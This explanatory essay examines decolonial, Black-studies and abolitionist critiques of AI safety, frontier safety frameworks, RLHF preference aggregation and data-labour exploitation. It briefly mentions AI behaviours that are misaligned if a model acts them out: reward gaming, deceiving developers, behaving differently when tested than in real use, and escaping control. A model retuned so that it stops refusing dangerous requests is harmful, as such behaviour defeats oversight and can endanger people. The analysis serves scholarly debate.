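# Critical and decolonial perspectives on AI safety and what they imply for research priorities

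## What AI safety and decolonial criticism mean

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its problems range from a chatbot that gives out recipes for nerve agents to a future system that its operators can no longer switch off. Critical and decolonial scholars study how power built up under colonial rule and racial hierarchy persists in present institutions. They argue that political questions come before the technical ones: who defines harm, whose harm counts, and who controls the systems. Accepting that argument might change which tests researchers run and which work funders pay for, or only the words people use to describe work already under way. Some definitions are needed to distinguish these two outcomes.

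### The narrow and the broad sense of safety

In its narrow sense, AI safety means research to prevent misalignment (when a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend), serious misuse, loss of control and catastrophe involving highly capable AI systems. In its broad sense, it means work to prevent any serious harm from AI, including harm through its effects on society. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses the broad sense, which it defines to include technical, existential, ethical, socioeconomic and environmental risks.

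AI safety in the narrow sense takes its most practical form in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It also covers models that could speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI revised the framework, it moved persuasion to its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political campaigning (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Silva and Oduro (2026) compared the developers' frameworks in *Whose Safety?* and found that they converge on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber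 operations and loss of control.

Governments commissioned a broader survey, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

| Risk | Google | OpenAI | Bengio and colleagues |
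|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | Malicious use |
| Manipulation of opinion | Threshold | Outside the framework | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for misalignment and automated AI research | Threshold for self-improvement; autonomy under study | Malfunctions |
| Fraud, blackmail, sexual images made without consent | None | None | Malicious use |
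| Unreliable or false output | None | None | Malfunctions |
| Job losses | None | None | Systemic risks |
| Weakened human autonomy | None | None | Systemic risks |
| Bias, privacy, environmental damage, copyright | None | None | In the 2025 edition, dropped in 2026 |

A company may still work on a problem marked "None" in this table. Google, for example, leaves other risks to its wider responsibility practices, outside the framework. In the last row, Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where they judged the science least developed. They left fairness and rights to other bodies, such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that the broader of the two kinds of document no longer covers several of the harms that most concern the critics.

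A system can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The Blueprint calls for independent audits, limits on data use and protection from discrimination while a system runs as intended, but a model that passes every audit for bias could still help someone kill thousands. SB 1047's drafters aimed to prevent incidents with mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a hiring model that screens out women could satisfy the bill. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that several communities can cooperate on without agreeing on what it is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, grouped civil rights, labour and biosecurity under one heading. The term's loose meaning makes coalitions possible,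 but it also lets people believe they agree about safety when they would fund quite different work.

### Evaluations and capability thresholds

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model does, how well people perform when using it, or what its deployment changes. For example, researchers can ask a model virology questions, test whether novices do better at a laboratory task with the model than without it, or count who gets treated at a hospital that has bought the system.

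A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons: the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, beyond what other public tools and research allow. Because it compares the model with those other sources, the threshold measures what the model adds.

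Google's procedure shows how tests and thresholds work together. Staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and define the threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for one of them. They then run "early warning evaluations", designed to alert them before a model reaches the threshold. After an alert, they assess how close the model is and plan a response, usually tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers it runs on) and closer monitoring of its users. Finally, they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues call this type of policy an if-then commitment. The required response varies between developers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, lists conditions for halting development in eight of them.

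These commitments can alter what a company does. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity as a model that can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused the work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. Eleven days after the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting the Preparedness Framework itself. Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,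 Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the model the company's first at the Critical cyber level. A risk threshold can therefore stop work inside a company, but most developers have set none for discrimination.

Test results from before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and models have become better at telling tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues call this weakness the evaluation gap. Critics also object that a threshold measures the model, while many of the harms they study depend just as much on the institution that uses it.

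### Why AI ethics is a separate field

AI ethics is research on how AI harms people and groups, such as through discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. Silva and Oduro trace it to studies of systems already in use, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on face analysis, Safiya Noble on search engines, and Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on health care. Its researchers created their own venues, including the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

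A health-care study retold in *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) shows why ethics researchers felt they needed a different approach. American health systems used a prediction algorithm to pick patients for a programme of extra care, based on how much each patient's care cost. It rejected Black patients at a higher rate than white ones, denying care to people who needed it. The software was not dangerous in the frameworks' sense. It had no frontier capability, so no capability threshold would have caught it. Nobody misused it, and it held down spending as its buyers wanted. Ethics researchers therefore tend to work sociotechnically, treating harm as arising from a system together with the people and institutions around it.

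Silva and Oduro point out that researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics worry about opaque models and human oversight, so the split between the fields should not be overstated. They fault ethicists, too, for misreading how discrimination works in practice and for treating questions rooted in Western philosophy as universal.

### Colonialism, coloniality and the scholarship around them

*Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) describes historical colonialism as domination over a people and its culture, together with the appropriation of its wealth, labour and natural environment. Under British rule in Kenya, for example, settlers took highland farms, and schools taught in English and punished children for speaking Gikuyu.

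Kenya became independent in 1963, but English remained the language of its universities and higher courts. Scholars would call this an example of coloniality, meaning the patterns of power, labour and knowledge that colonial rule set up and that persist after it formally ends. The concept comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who located these patterns in the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Racial categories, which colonisers presented as science, linked these four domains. Muldoon and Wu see coloniality in the work behind AI, where stable, well-paid jobs are in Western technology hubs and precarious, low-paid ones go to workers in what they call the majority world. (Many writers now say Global Majority, for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas.) To call this coloniality is to claim that colonial history explains why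 wages are low there and who profits, which is a stronger claim than that firms send work wherever wages are low.

Postcolonial scholarship studies how colonial rule affected the culture and knowledge of both colonisers and colonised. Edward Said, for example, read Jane Austen's *Mansfield Park* alongside the Antiguan plantation that helps pay for the house. Decolonial scholarship traces coloniality in present institutions and also seeks to undo it. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, for example, wanted English to stop being the unquestioned medium of teaching.

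Decolonial scholars disagree about how much of colonialism's legacy to undo. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation, the end of colonial government, from structural decolonisation, which seeks to undo what remains of colonialism in economics, language and habits of thought. Among those who want structural decolonisation, some would stop imitating the West and centre their own histories and problems. Others would keep existing knowledge and make room for alternatives. A third group asks scientists to start from the needs of marginalised people, and to examine who is left out and whose interest the work serves. These demands differ greatly in scope, so a research funder cannot tell what to do from the word "decolonial" alone. Mohamed and colleagues also warn fellow decolonial scholars against dividing the world into the West and the rest, and against speaking for the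 oppressed.

Much of this work belongs to critical theory, whose practitioners identify the assumptions that a field takes for granted and ask what power those assumptions serve. Wang borrows an example from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman in which a logician writes that a subject S knows some proposition p, and a feminist critic asks who S is. A critic of AI safety can likewise ask who is meant by the "humanity" that the field proposes to protect.

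Liberation-based scholarship, which comes from Black studies, abolitionism and related movements, judges institutions by whether they free oppressed people. Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all human beings. Liberation can be a more demanding standard than fairness. For example, an abolitionist would ask whether the police should have a face-recognition system at all, even if its error rates were equal for every race.

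### How the term travelled

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate the people who made them. "AI safety" became the usual name for a research field only in the 2010s, through technical agendas such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues set out engineering problems like a system that games its own reward. In 2017 a meeting at Asilomar in California produced a set of principles. Mohamed and colleagues object that these principles concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence without asking whose values they represented, or recognizing that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such risks first.

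Governments took up the term "AI safety" after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In November 2023 the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, whose declaration focused on risks from frontier AI but also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy. US Vice President Kamala Harris emphasised these latter concerns, asking whether the threat is not existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks.

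Governments then began to drop the word "safety" from official titles. France held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, India held an "AI Impact Summit" in 2026, and some of the institutes replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. Meanwhile, the frameworks gained legal counterparts. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

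### What would count as a change

A framing can add items to a research agenda, reorder it, or change who decides what goes on it. These three criteria are this reference's own.

Tests in a new language illustrate all three. Segun and colleagues call for benchmarks, or standardised tests, in more than 25 African languages. Suppose a developer already checks in English whether its model refuses to help with a biological weapon, and then translates the questions into Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Niger. This adds an item but leaves the list of dangers and their order unchanged. The addition may still be well worth making. Bengio and colleagues report that current systems underperform in languages that are rare in their training data, so a pass in English is weak evidence about Hausa.

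The developer reorders its agenda if it decides that bad medical advice in Hausa can delay a release and moves staff from another project to test for it, which means other work has to wait. But the developer still makes the decisions. That changes only when people outside the company, such as nurses and election officials in the Nigerian city of Kano, choose what to test and what counts as failure, and have enough access to the model and enough authority to make the developer act on the results. They might keep the weapons questions, or drop them and look first for false reports about polling stations.

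Published lists of tests show additions to the agenda, budgets and delayed releases show reordering, and cases where outsiders overruled the developer show a transfer of authority. A new mission statement without any of this evidence changes only how the work is described. This measure captures how much a framing changes the agenda, not how much good it does. Translating a weapons test into another language could prevent more harm than setting up a community council that never gets access to the model.

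## The decolonial case that AI continues colonial power

Decolonial scholars of AI argue that colonial rule left some countries with low wages and weak labour laws, and many institutions with the habit of treating European knowledge as universal. They argue that AI companies now profit from these conditions and make them worse. If so, correcting one biased model or raising one group's pay does not remove the cause of the harm.

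Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac gave the claim its best-known form in 2020. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the argument had supporters inside the industry early on. The three researchers borrow a pair of terms from the study of empire. A metropole is a centre of power, as London was to Nairobi, and the periphery is what it dominates. They suggest that technology companies are today's metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. They call the resulting pattern algorithmic coloniality and divide it into oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

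### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated systems perpetuate an existing social hierarchy. Hate-speech detectors mark Black and queer slang as toxic, for example, and airport scanners single out trans travellers for extra checks. Fairness researchers had documented such cases before 2020. Mohamed and colleagues add a comparison of American predictive policing, India's Aadhaar identity system and a New Zealand child-welfare programme whose algorithms initially targeted Māori families. They want researchers to look beyond North American categories of identity and harm. A test for bias between Black and white Americans, for example, would miss a system that disadvantages lower-caste people in India.

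In algorithmic exploitation, companies take unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. One example is paying remote "ghost workers" low wages to label training data. Another is beta-testing unfinished systems on people with the least legal protection. Mohamed and colleagues' main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that developed its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election. They argue that it chose those countries partly for their weak data protection, and that it meant to use the tools later in American and British votes. Nigeria's election could have been a rehearsal for the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election, but Kenya's could not, because it took place in August 2017, after both. The criticism about weaker legal protection holds regardless of the order of the votes.

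Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in the debate. Governments there may adopt standards they did not help write. Governments can sometimes refuse, though. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on data flows, because they did not see their priorities in it.

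Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics in response. In "critical technical practice", a term from the computer scientist Philip Agre, engineers question their own assumptions while they build, instead of leaving criticism to a later ethics review. In safety research, this would mean asking whose values a system should follow while working out how to make it follow them. Through "reverse tutelage", developers in the metropole learn from the people their systems affect. For example, users of a model that scores online comments for toxicity exposed its failings, and its developers documented improvements in later versions. The third tactic is to build new political communities in which developers treat affected people as allies rather than as recipients of charity. Mohamed and colleagues point to groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning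 researchers.

The toxicity model is evidence that reverse tutelage can improve a product. But its developers still chose which complaints to act on, so users added to the agenda without gaining authority over it.

### Minerals, labour, knowledge and data

Muldoon and Wu argue that colonial patterns shape how companies produce AI as well as how people use it. They begin with what they call the colonial supply chain, which provides the cobalt, lithium, tantalum and other metals in AI hardware. Africa supplies 60% of the world's tantalum. Mining has polluted rivers in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the people closest to the mines often get the least value from them. The same metals go into phones and electric cars, so this argument applies to the whole electronics industry. How strongly it counts against AI depends on how much of the demand for these metals AI causes, which Muldoon and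 Wu do not estimate.

Muldoon and Wu next trace the unequal division of AI work, including today's low-paid labelling, to colonialism. Colonial economies reserved wages and administrative posts largely for white people and forced others into slavery or serfdom.

They also argue that AI spreads Western knowledge under the name of general intelligence. ImageNet, a photograph collection used worldwide to train vision systems, drew 45% of its images from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. A system trained on it might recognise an American wedding but not an Indian one. Adding Indian photographs would correct the proportions, but it would not address Muldoon and Wu's objection that a small group of developers chooses the categories and presents them as neutral.

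Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that platforms treat everyday social life as empires treated land and minerals, as free for the taking. They call this data colonialism and consider it a new form of colonialism rather than a leftover of the old one. Teenagers in Ohio and Nairobi both supply the raw material, and the main beneficiaries are elites in the United States and China. Muldoon and Wu report that the theory therefore gives less weight to the division between North and South. Like Mumford, another critic, they worry that it neglects what decolonial thinkers cared about most, the false claim that European knowledge is universal. The theory also has trouble explaining why some people fare so much worse than others, since it implies that nearly everyone with a phone is colonised.

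### The charge against alignment

The argument about knowledge bears directly on AI safety in the narrow sense, because safety researchers try to align models with human values. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers from a model and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then tune the first to produce answers that the second scores highly.

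Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (2026), object that this procedure treats preferences as neutral inputs. They argue that people form their preferences under unequal conditions, which also determine whose preferences developers collect. Adding up these preferences can then reproduce an old hierarchy and make it look like a technical result. Their conceptual paper reports no experiments, so a small example may help clarify the objection.

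Suppose that developers in Australia are training an assistant to write death notices. It can print the dead person's name and photograph straight away, or it can first ask whether the family wants them shown. In many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, people avoid the name and image of someone who has recently died. The developers ask 100 people to rate printing without asking, on a scale from −10 to +10. Ninety-five of them have no such custom, find the question a nuisance and answer +2. Five keep the custom and answer −10. The average is:

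0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−10) = 1.4

This is above zero, so the assistant prints the photograph.

Developers usually ask which answer people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. A vote of 95 to 5 gives odds of 19 to 1, which the standard statistical model converts into a reward gap of ln 19, or about 2.9. The data don't show the five people's distress, since mild dislike would have produced the same vote. If the assistant started with even odds of printing or asking, tuning moves them to 19^(1/β) to 1 in the majority's favour, where β sets how strongly the developers hold the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.5, the odds are 361 to 1, so the assistant follows the custom about once in 360 notices, even though one person in twenty keeps it.

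A real assistant might do better, because it may know about the custom from its training text and can respond to what the user tells it. But Zhang and Lu's objection is about more than the arithmetic. If the five have watched newspapers ignore the custom all their lives, expect nothing better and answer −3, the average rises to 1.75. The five people's objection therefore counts for less when others have ignored them more thoroughly.

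Giving the two groups equal weight would fix this case, but it only changes which group wins and still produces a single rule. The average becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4, so the assistant asks everybody, which is a minor inconvenience. If the minority had wanted no photographs of any dead person, the same weights would have imposed its rule on all Australians.

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) rejects the assumption that one moral code suits everyone, which he calls "moral absolutism", and argues that colonisers used it to displace the values of the peoples they ruled. His alternative comes from Hindu thought, which distinguishes common norms, such as telling the truth and not harming others, from *viśeṣa-dharma*, the right conduct for a particular person in a particular situation. For example, a doctor may believe in honesty and still lie to spare a patient a shock. Under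 this approach to the death notices, a newspaper serving a community with the custom would set its assistant to ask first, while another newspaper would set its assistant to print without asking.

For that to work, Varshney argues, local developers need models that are open enough to retune and cheap enough to run. He says the values should come from the communities that will use the model, and they need not be commands, since many traditions teach morality through stories. He cites UlizaLlama, a model built by Jacaranda Health. It trained Meta's open Llama 2 model on 322 million tokens (word fragments) of Kiswahili, then trained it to answer questions about health and farming in East Africa. Varshney works for IBM, a member of an alliance that promotes open models, and he discloses the connection.

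Zhang and Lu would give more authority to the people most exposed to harm, in this case the mourners. They also warn against treating "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" as groups with a single set of preferences. A well-paid programmer and a content moderator with insecure work may live in the same city and need different things from an AI system. On their view, the developers should let the families who would suffer from a mistake shape the rule and contest its results, rather than look for the average Aboriginal opinion. They offer no way to measure exposure, and they describe their proposal as a critical lens more than a design.

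Neither proposal removes the need to settle conflicts. A man's Aboriginal mother might want no photograph of him, while his non-Aboriginal widow insists on one. Both are mourners, and both customs apply. Someone has to choose a rule for such cases, perhaps that the closest relative decides or that any objection is enough, and that rule will favour one of the women. The decolonial alternative offers a real gain by reducing the range of cases in which developers must impose a common rule, but it does not eliminate them.

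Communities also contain people who dissent from their customs, and others who claim to speak for everyone. Varshney acknowledges that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial language to justify violence against Muslims, which he calls a perversion of the theory. He offers developers no procedure for telling a legitimate spokesman from a bully.

Varshney's demand for openness also conflicts with preventing catastrophes. Anyone who can retune a model to respect a mourning custom can usually also retune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Varshney links to an open model whose alignment someone had removed. He replies that open models add negligible risk, and that dismantling such worries, which he considers paternalistic, is part of decolonisation. He was writing about models like Llama 3, and his reply is much weaker for a model such as OpenAI's Astra, which the company places at a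 "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

Varshney is more persuasive about who sets the values now. The workers who compare answers for RLHF often do not express their own preferences. He reports that the firms employing them enforce the developer's values, in the mildest case by withholding pay. Anthropic trained its model Claude to follow a written "constitution", which its own staff had compiled from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When the developer has chosen the values in advance, the complaint about averaging does not apply, and the question of authority becomes more pressing.

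### Is "colonial" an explanation or an analogy?

The claim that companies take data as empires took land is an analogy. It may help people notice something, but no fact about Kenya or India could prove it wrong. Evidence can, however, count against the claim that Kenyan labellers earn little partly because Britain ruled Kenya, since that claim proposes an explanation.

Some evidence supports the explanation. Mohamed and colleagues cite the economists Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego, who compared regions within countries of the Americas and found that places where colonisers had relied on exploited labour tend to be poorer today. The effects of colonial rule can therefore last for centuries, although a study of the Americas cannot show how much they matter in Nairobi. In Kenya, colonial rule plausibly also has an effect through language, since the English-language education Britain left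 behind equips people to label text for an American company.

Where the workers live is weaker evidence. Muldoon and Wu list India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines as the countries with the most online pieceworkers outside the United States. All five are former colonies, but so are most of the world's poorer countries, and a company that cared only about low wages would probably have hired in similar places. Venezuela became a major source of labellers after its economy collapsed in the 2010s, about two centuries after it broke with Spain. Colonial history probably helps explain who is available to do this work, in which language and for what pay, but it explains less about why companies look for cheap labour, since they do that wherever they can find it.

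Other critics say the comparison fails because historical colonialism was physically brutal and data collection is not. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, replies that governments use AI to locate, classify and imprison people, and that these harms recall colonial policing. This is a good answer where police or armies use the system, but a much weaker argument that an online shop recording its customers' purchases resembles a colonial government.

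Data work in Kenya, the standard example, is mixed evidence. Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm, employed Kenyans to label violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. Muldoon and Wu, citing a 2023 investigation by the journalist Billy Perrigo, report that the workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. They worked nine-hour shifts reading descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and some said that the work had scarred them mentally. But Sama gave them employment contracts, which most workers on the large online platforms lack, and it claims to have lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out of poverty. Varshney also mentions exceptional cases in which data work has improved the lives of workers and their communities.

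Sama's figure comes from the company itself. Testing it would require knowing what similar Kenyans earned without the job, including those in informal work, where most Kenyans make their living. But a worker can be better off with a job than without it and still be exploited by the employer. The pay and the psychological injuries support a charge of exploitation even if Sama's figure is accurate. Whether the exploitation is also colonial matters mainly for the remedy. Higher pay and proper counselling would address the immediate complaint, but Muldoon and Wu would still ask why the profits and the decisions stay in California.

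### Agency, land and co-optation

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to the whole approach in *Against Decolonisation* (2022), though Hull (2023), in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, quotes him as calling the prevailing negative view of colonialism justified. African Arguments' *Is it time to abandon decolonisation?* explains that he would reserve "decolonisation" for self-government in politics and economics, which his book calls Decolonisation1. The book argues that extending the term to culture and ideas, which he calls Decolonisation2, fails to take African agency seriously, because scholars who trace everything in African thought back to the coloniser present Africans only as people to whom things happened.

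His objection weakens part of the case about alignment. Varshney treats the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of moral universalism that can be criticized for coloniality. Yet Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate who had campaigned against British rule, got its drafters to replace "all men" with "all human beings". Calling the document simply Western ignores her contribution. Varshney could answer that most of Africa was still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. Both points are true, and together they suggest that people should judge a universal principle by its content and by who can now revise it, rather than by where it came from.

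Agency matters in the Kenyan case as well. The Kenyan government sets the minimum wage and can enforce its labour laws. In May 2023 more than 150 workers who had labelled data or moderated content for foreign technology companies voted in Nairobi to form a union. An account that mentions only Silicon Valley leaves these people out, but the better decolonial writers include them. Mohamed and colleagues base reverse tutelage on historical research showing that colonised people changed opinion in the metropole through revolt and organisation. Mollema quotes the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who holds that the commercial and the "cognitive" empire are intertwined, so that economic self-government alone would leave part of colonial power in place. Táíwò's objection therefore defeats careless versions of the theory, and it gives careful decolonial writers a reason to study African governments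 and unions as closely as they study American companies.

Tuck and Yang (2012) object from the opposite side in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*. They argue that in settler societies such as the United States, where the colonisers came to stay, decolonisation means giving land back to Indigenous peoples. They also argue that people who speak of decolonising schools or methods often relieve their guilt while keeping the land. Two of the habits they criticise appear in writing about AI. The first is calling many kinds of oppression colonial without saying how each relates to the taking of land. Mohamed and colleagues come close to this when they group an election in Kenya, child welfare among Māori and predictive policing in New Orleans under beta-testing. The second is treating a change of mind as the whole of decolonisation. Critical technical practice could easily become an example, since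 engineers can examine their assumptions for years without giving anything up.

Tuck and Yang leave room for some colonial accounts of technology. They describe a separate, external colonialism that extracts things from a territory to enrich people elsewhere, and their examples include workers and the minerals in high-tech devices. Muldoon and Wu's mines literally fit that definition. Tuck and Yang say that decolonisation in such cases could involve the formerly colonised seizing imperial wealth, which is far from what most AI researchers mean by the word. Mohamed and colleagues can reply that they openly chose structural rather than territorial decolonisation as their subject. That is fair as a matter of definition, but it leaves open what an Indigenous community would get back.

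Mollema, who supports decolonising AI, fears that companies will co-opt the idea. He warns that reverse tutelage can repeat the narrative of Western generosity, with a powerful North "allowing" the South to take part. A company can invite affected people to a workshop, call the result participatory and keep extracting data and minerals. He wants decolonisation to be revolutionary, and he uses the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe's term "disenclosure" for removing the political, ecological and epistemic barriers that AI creates or reinforces.

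Mollema's warning is easier to apply than his remedy, because any project that a laboratory or research funder could start next year falls short of a revolution, and so they cannot use that standard to tell a good project from a bad one. He still sees a role for reverse tutelage, because the people subject to a system are the first to see what goes wrong. He also mentions the critic Dan McQuillan's proposal for "people's councils", in which workers or citizens affected by a particular AI system would organise to counter the companies and governments that run it. Such a council would be harder to co-opt than a workshop if its members set their own agenda and could block a system's deployment.

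## The Black studies and abolitionist case about whose safety counts

AI safety researchers often say they want to protect humanity, but scholars in Black studies argue that Western institutions have long used "humanity" to mean a much smaller group. If so, safety researchers could sincerely intend to protect everyone and still overlook dangers to Black people, because they would not classify those dangers as safety problems.

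### Wynter's argument about "Man"

Sylvia Wynter made the fullest version of this case in a 2003 essay on what she called the coloniality of being. In her account, every society has a "descriptive statement", a shared picture of what a human being is, from which its members learn whose welfare matters most. Medieval Christians sorted people into the redeemed and the fallen. Renaissance thinkers sorted them into the rational and the irrational, and placed Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans in the second group. In the nineteenth century, writers who borrowed from Darwin described the same peoples as evolution's failures. Wynter calls the white, bourgeois Westerner on the favoured side "Man". She uses "overrepresentation" to mean treating him as the whole species, which makes whatever protects him seem to protect everyone.

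In 1994, Sylvia Wynter wrote that officials in Los Angeles used the initials N.H.I., for "no humans involved", in cases that concerned the rights of young, jobless Black men. The officials meant that the cases did not matter much, though they knew that these men belonged to the human species.

Silva and Oduro apply the idea to AI, arguing that the scope of AI safety works as a descriptive statement because it determines whose harm people call a catastrophe and whose they call bias. Their argument has five premises, and evidence bears on some of them more directly than on others.

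| Premise | Can evidence test it? |
|---|---|
| The dominant Western idea of the human takes white, bourgeois Man as its model and defines him against Black and Indigenous people | Partly. Historians can check the texts and laws, but how far the idea dominated is a matter of interpretation |
| Western institutions still accept harm to Black people | Yes, one institution at a time |
| The scope of AI safety decides which harms developers and researchers act on | Yes, from developers' policies and published research |
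| Harms fall outside that scope because of who suffers them, not because they are mild | Yes, by comparing equally severe harms to different groups |
| Harm to Black people amounts to a catastrophe | Partly. Researchers can count deaths and injuries, but where catastrophe begins is a choice |

They conclude that nobody can achieve safety while leaving anti-Blackness unaddressed.

The premise about scope is well supported, because most developers have set no threshold for discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an ethics committee to review such cases, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Since these two companies have written such rules, the others could too.

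It is hard to show that safety researchers neglect some harms because of the victims' race. Silva and Oduro drew three predictions from Wynter and specified what would refute each. First, work on racial harm would stay out of the conferences that publish safety research, even as the field grew. Second, safety researchers would rely on measurements of models and seldom use evidence from people or from systems in use. Third, researchers would describe racial harm as bias even when a safety tool had caused it, as when a filter for toxic text penalises speakers of African American English. All three predictions held in the conference papers they analysed. They concede that their definitions classed most studies of social bias as ethics from the start, so they base their argument on measures that do not depend on those labels, such as the words each abstract uses for the harm.

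But specialisation among scientists is a simpler explanation, and it would produce much the same results. People who study whether a future model might deceive its developers have no victims to interview yet, and they publish alongside other machine-learning researchers. The filter for toxic text is the hardest case for this explanation, because the specialists' own tool causes the harm. Even so, only a comparison of equally severe harms could distinguish the two explanations, and Silva and Oduro did not measure severity.

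Suppose hospitals use a program on 10 million Black patients, and it raises each patient's yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. It would kill about 1,000 people a year. A safety policy built around mass-casualty incidents would miss these deaths, although it would cover a poisoning that killed 1,000 people in an afternoon. That supports Silva and Oduro's claim that severity does not determine which harms safety policies cover. But the same policy would miss the deaths if every patient were white. Google's and OpenAI's frameworks also leave out fraud and job losses, which hurt many white professionals. These policies select for sudden harm that a new capability makes possible.

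A rule that does not mention race can still disadvantage one race, much as a minimum height for firefighters excludes more women than men. If the worst harms that AI does to Black people are mostly gradual and spread across many decisions, a definition of catastrophe limited to sudden events will exclude most of those harms, whatever its drafters intended. This weaker claim has better support than the original, and it is enough to justify asking developers to count gradual harms. It does not depend on Wynter's history, though her work may help explain why so few people noticed the omission.

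Silva and Oduro also cite Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. When an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, all these other issues cease to matter. This is weak evidence that he leaves Black people out, since extinction would kill them too. Silva and Oduro's better point is that if only the loss of the whole species counts as existential, no harm to a single group can qualify, however terrible. A person can accept that definition and still think harms outside it deserve attention.

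### "Safety" as a word for policing

Silva and Oduro worry that readers will use their findings to absorb research on race into AI safety on the field's existing terms. Adding racial harm to the list of safety problems, an apparent remedy, could have that result. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) had already explained how such absorption might go wrong. Chen is policy director at Data & Society, the research institute where Oduro also works.

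Many people applauded Kamala Harris's speech at the time of the Bletchley summit for widening the meaning of AI safety. Chen, responding to the speech, feared that the broad label would narrow the range of solutions. He took this warning from *The First Civil Right*, a history of American prisons by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa.

In the late 1940s white mobs were attacking Black Americans, and President Truman's administration promised everyone a "right to safety and security". Officials defined this as freedom from "lawless violence", which implied that violence was legitimate if it followed proper procedure. The goal moved from ending racial violence to modernising the police, and many reformers could demand only that officers search, arrest and imprison people fairly. Murakawa argues that these well-meant measures helped build the later prison system.

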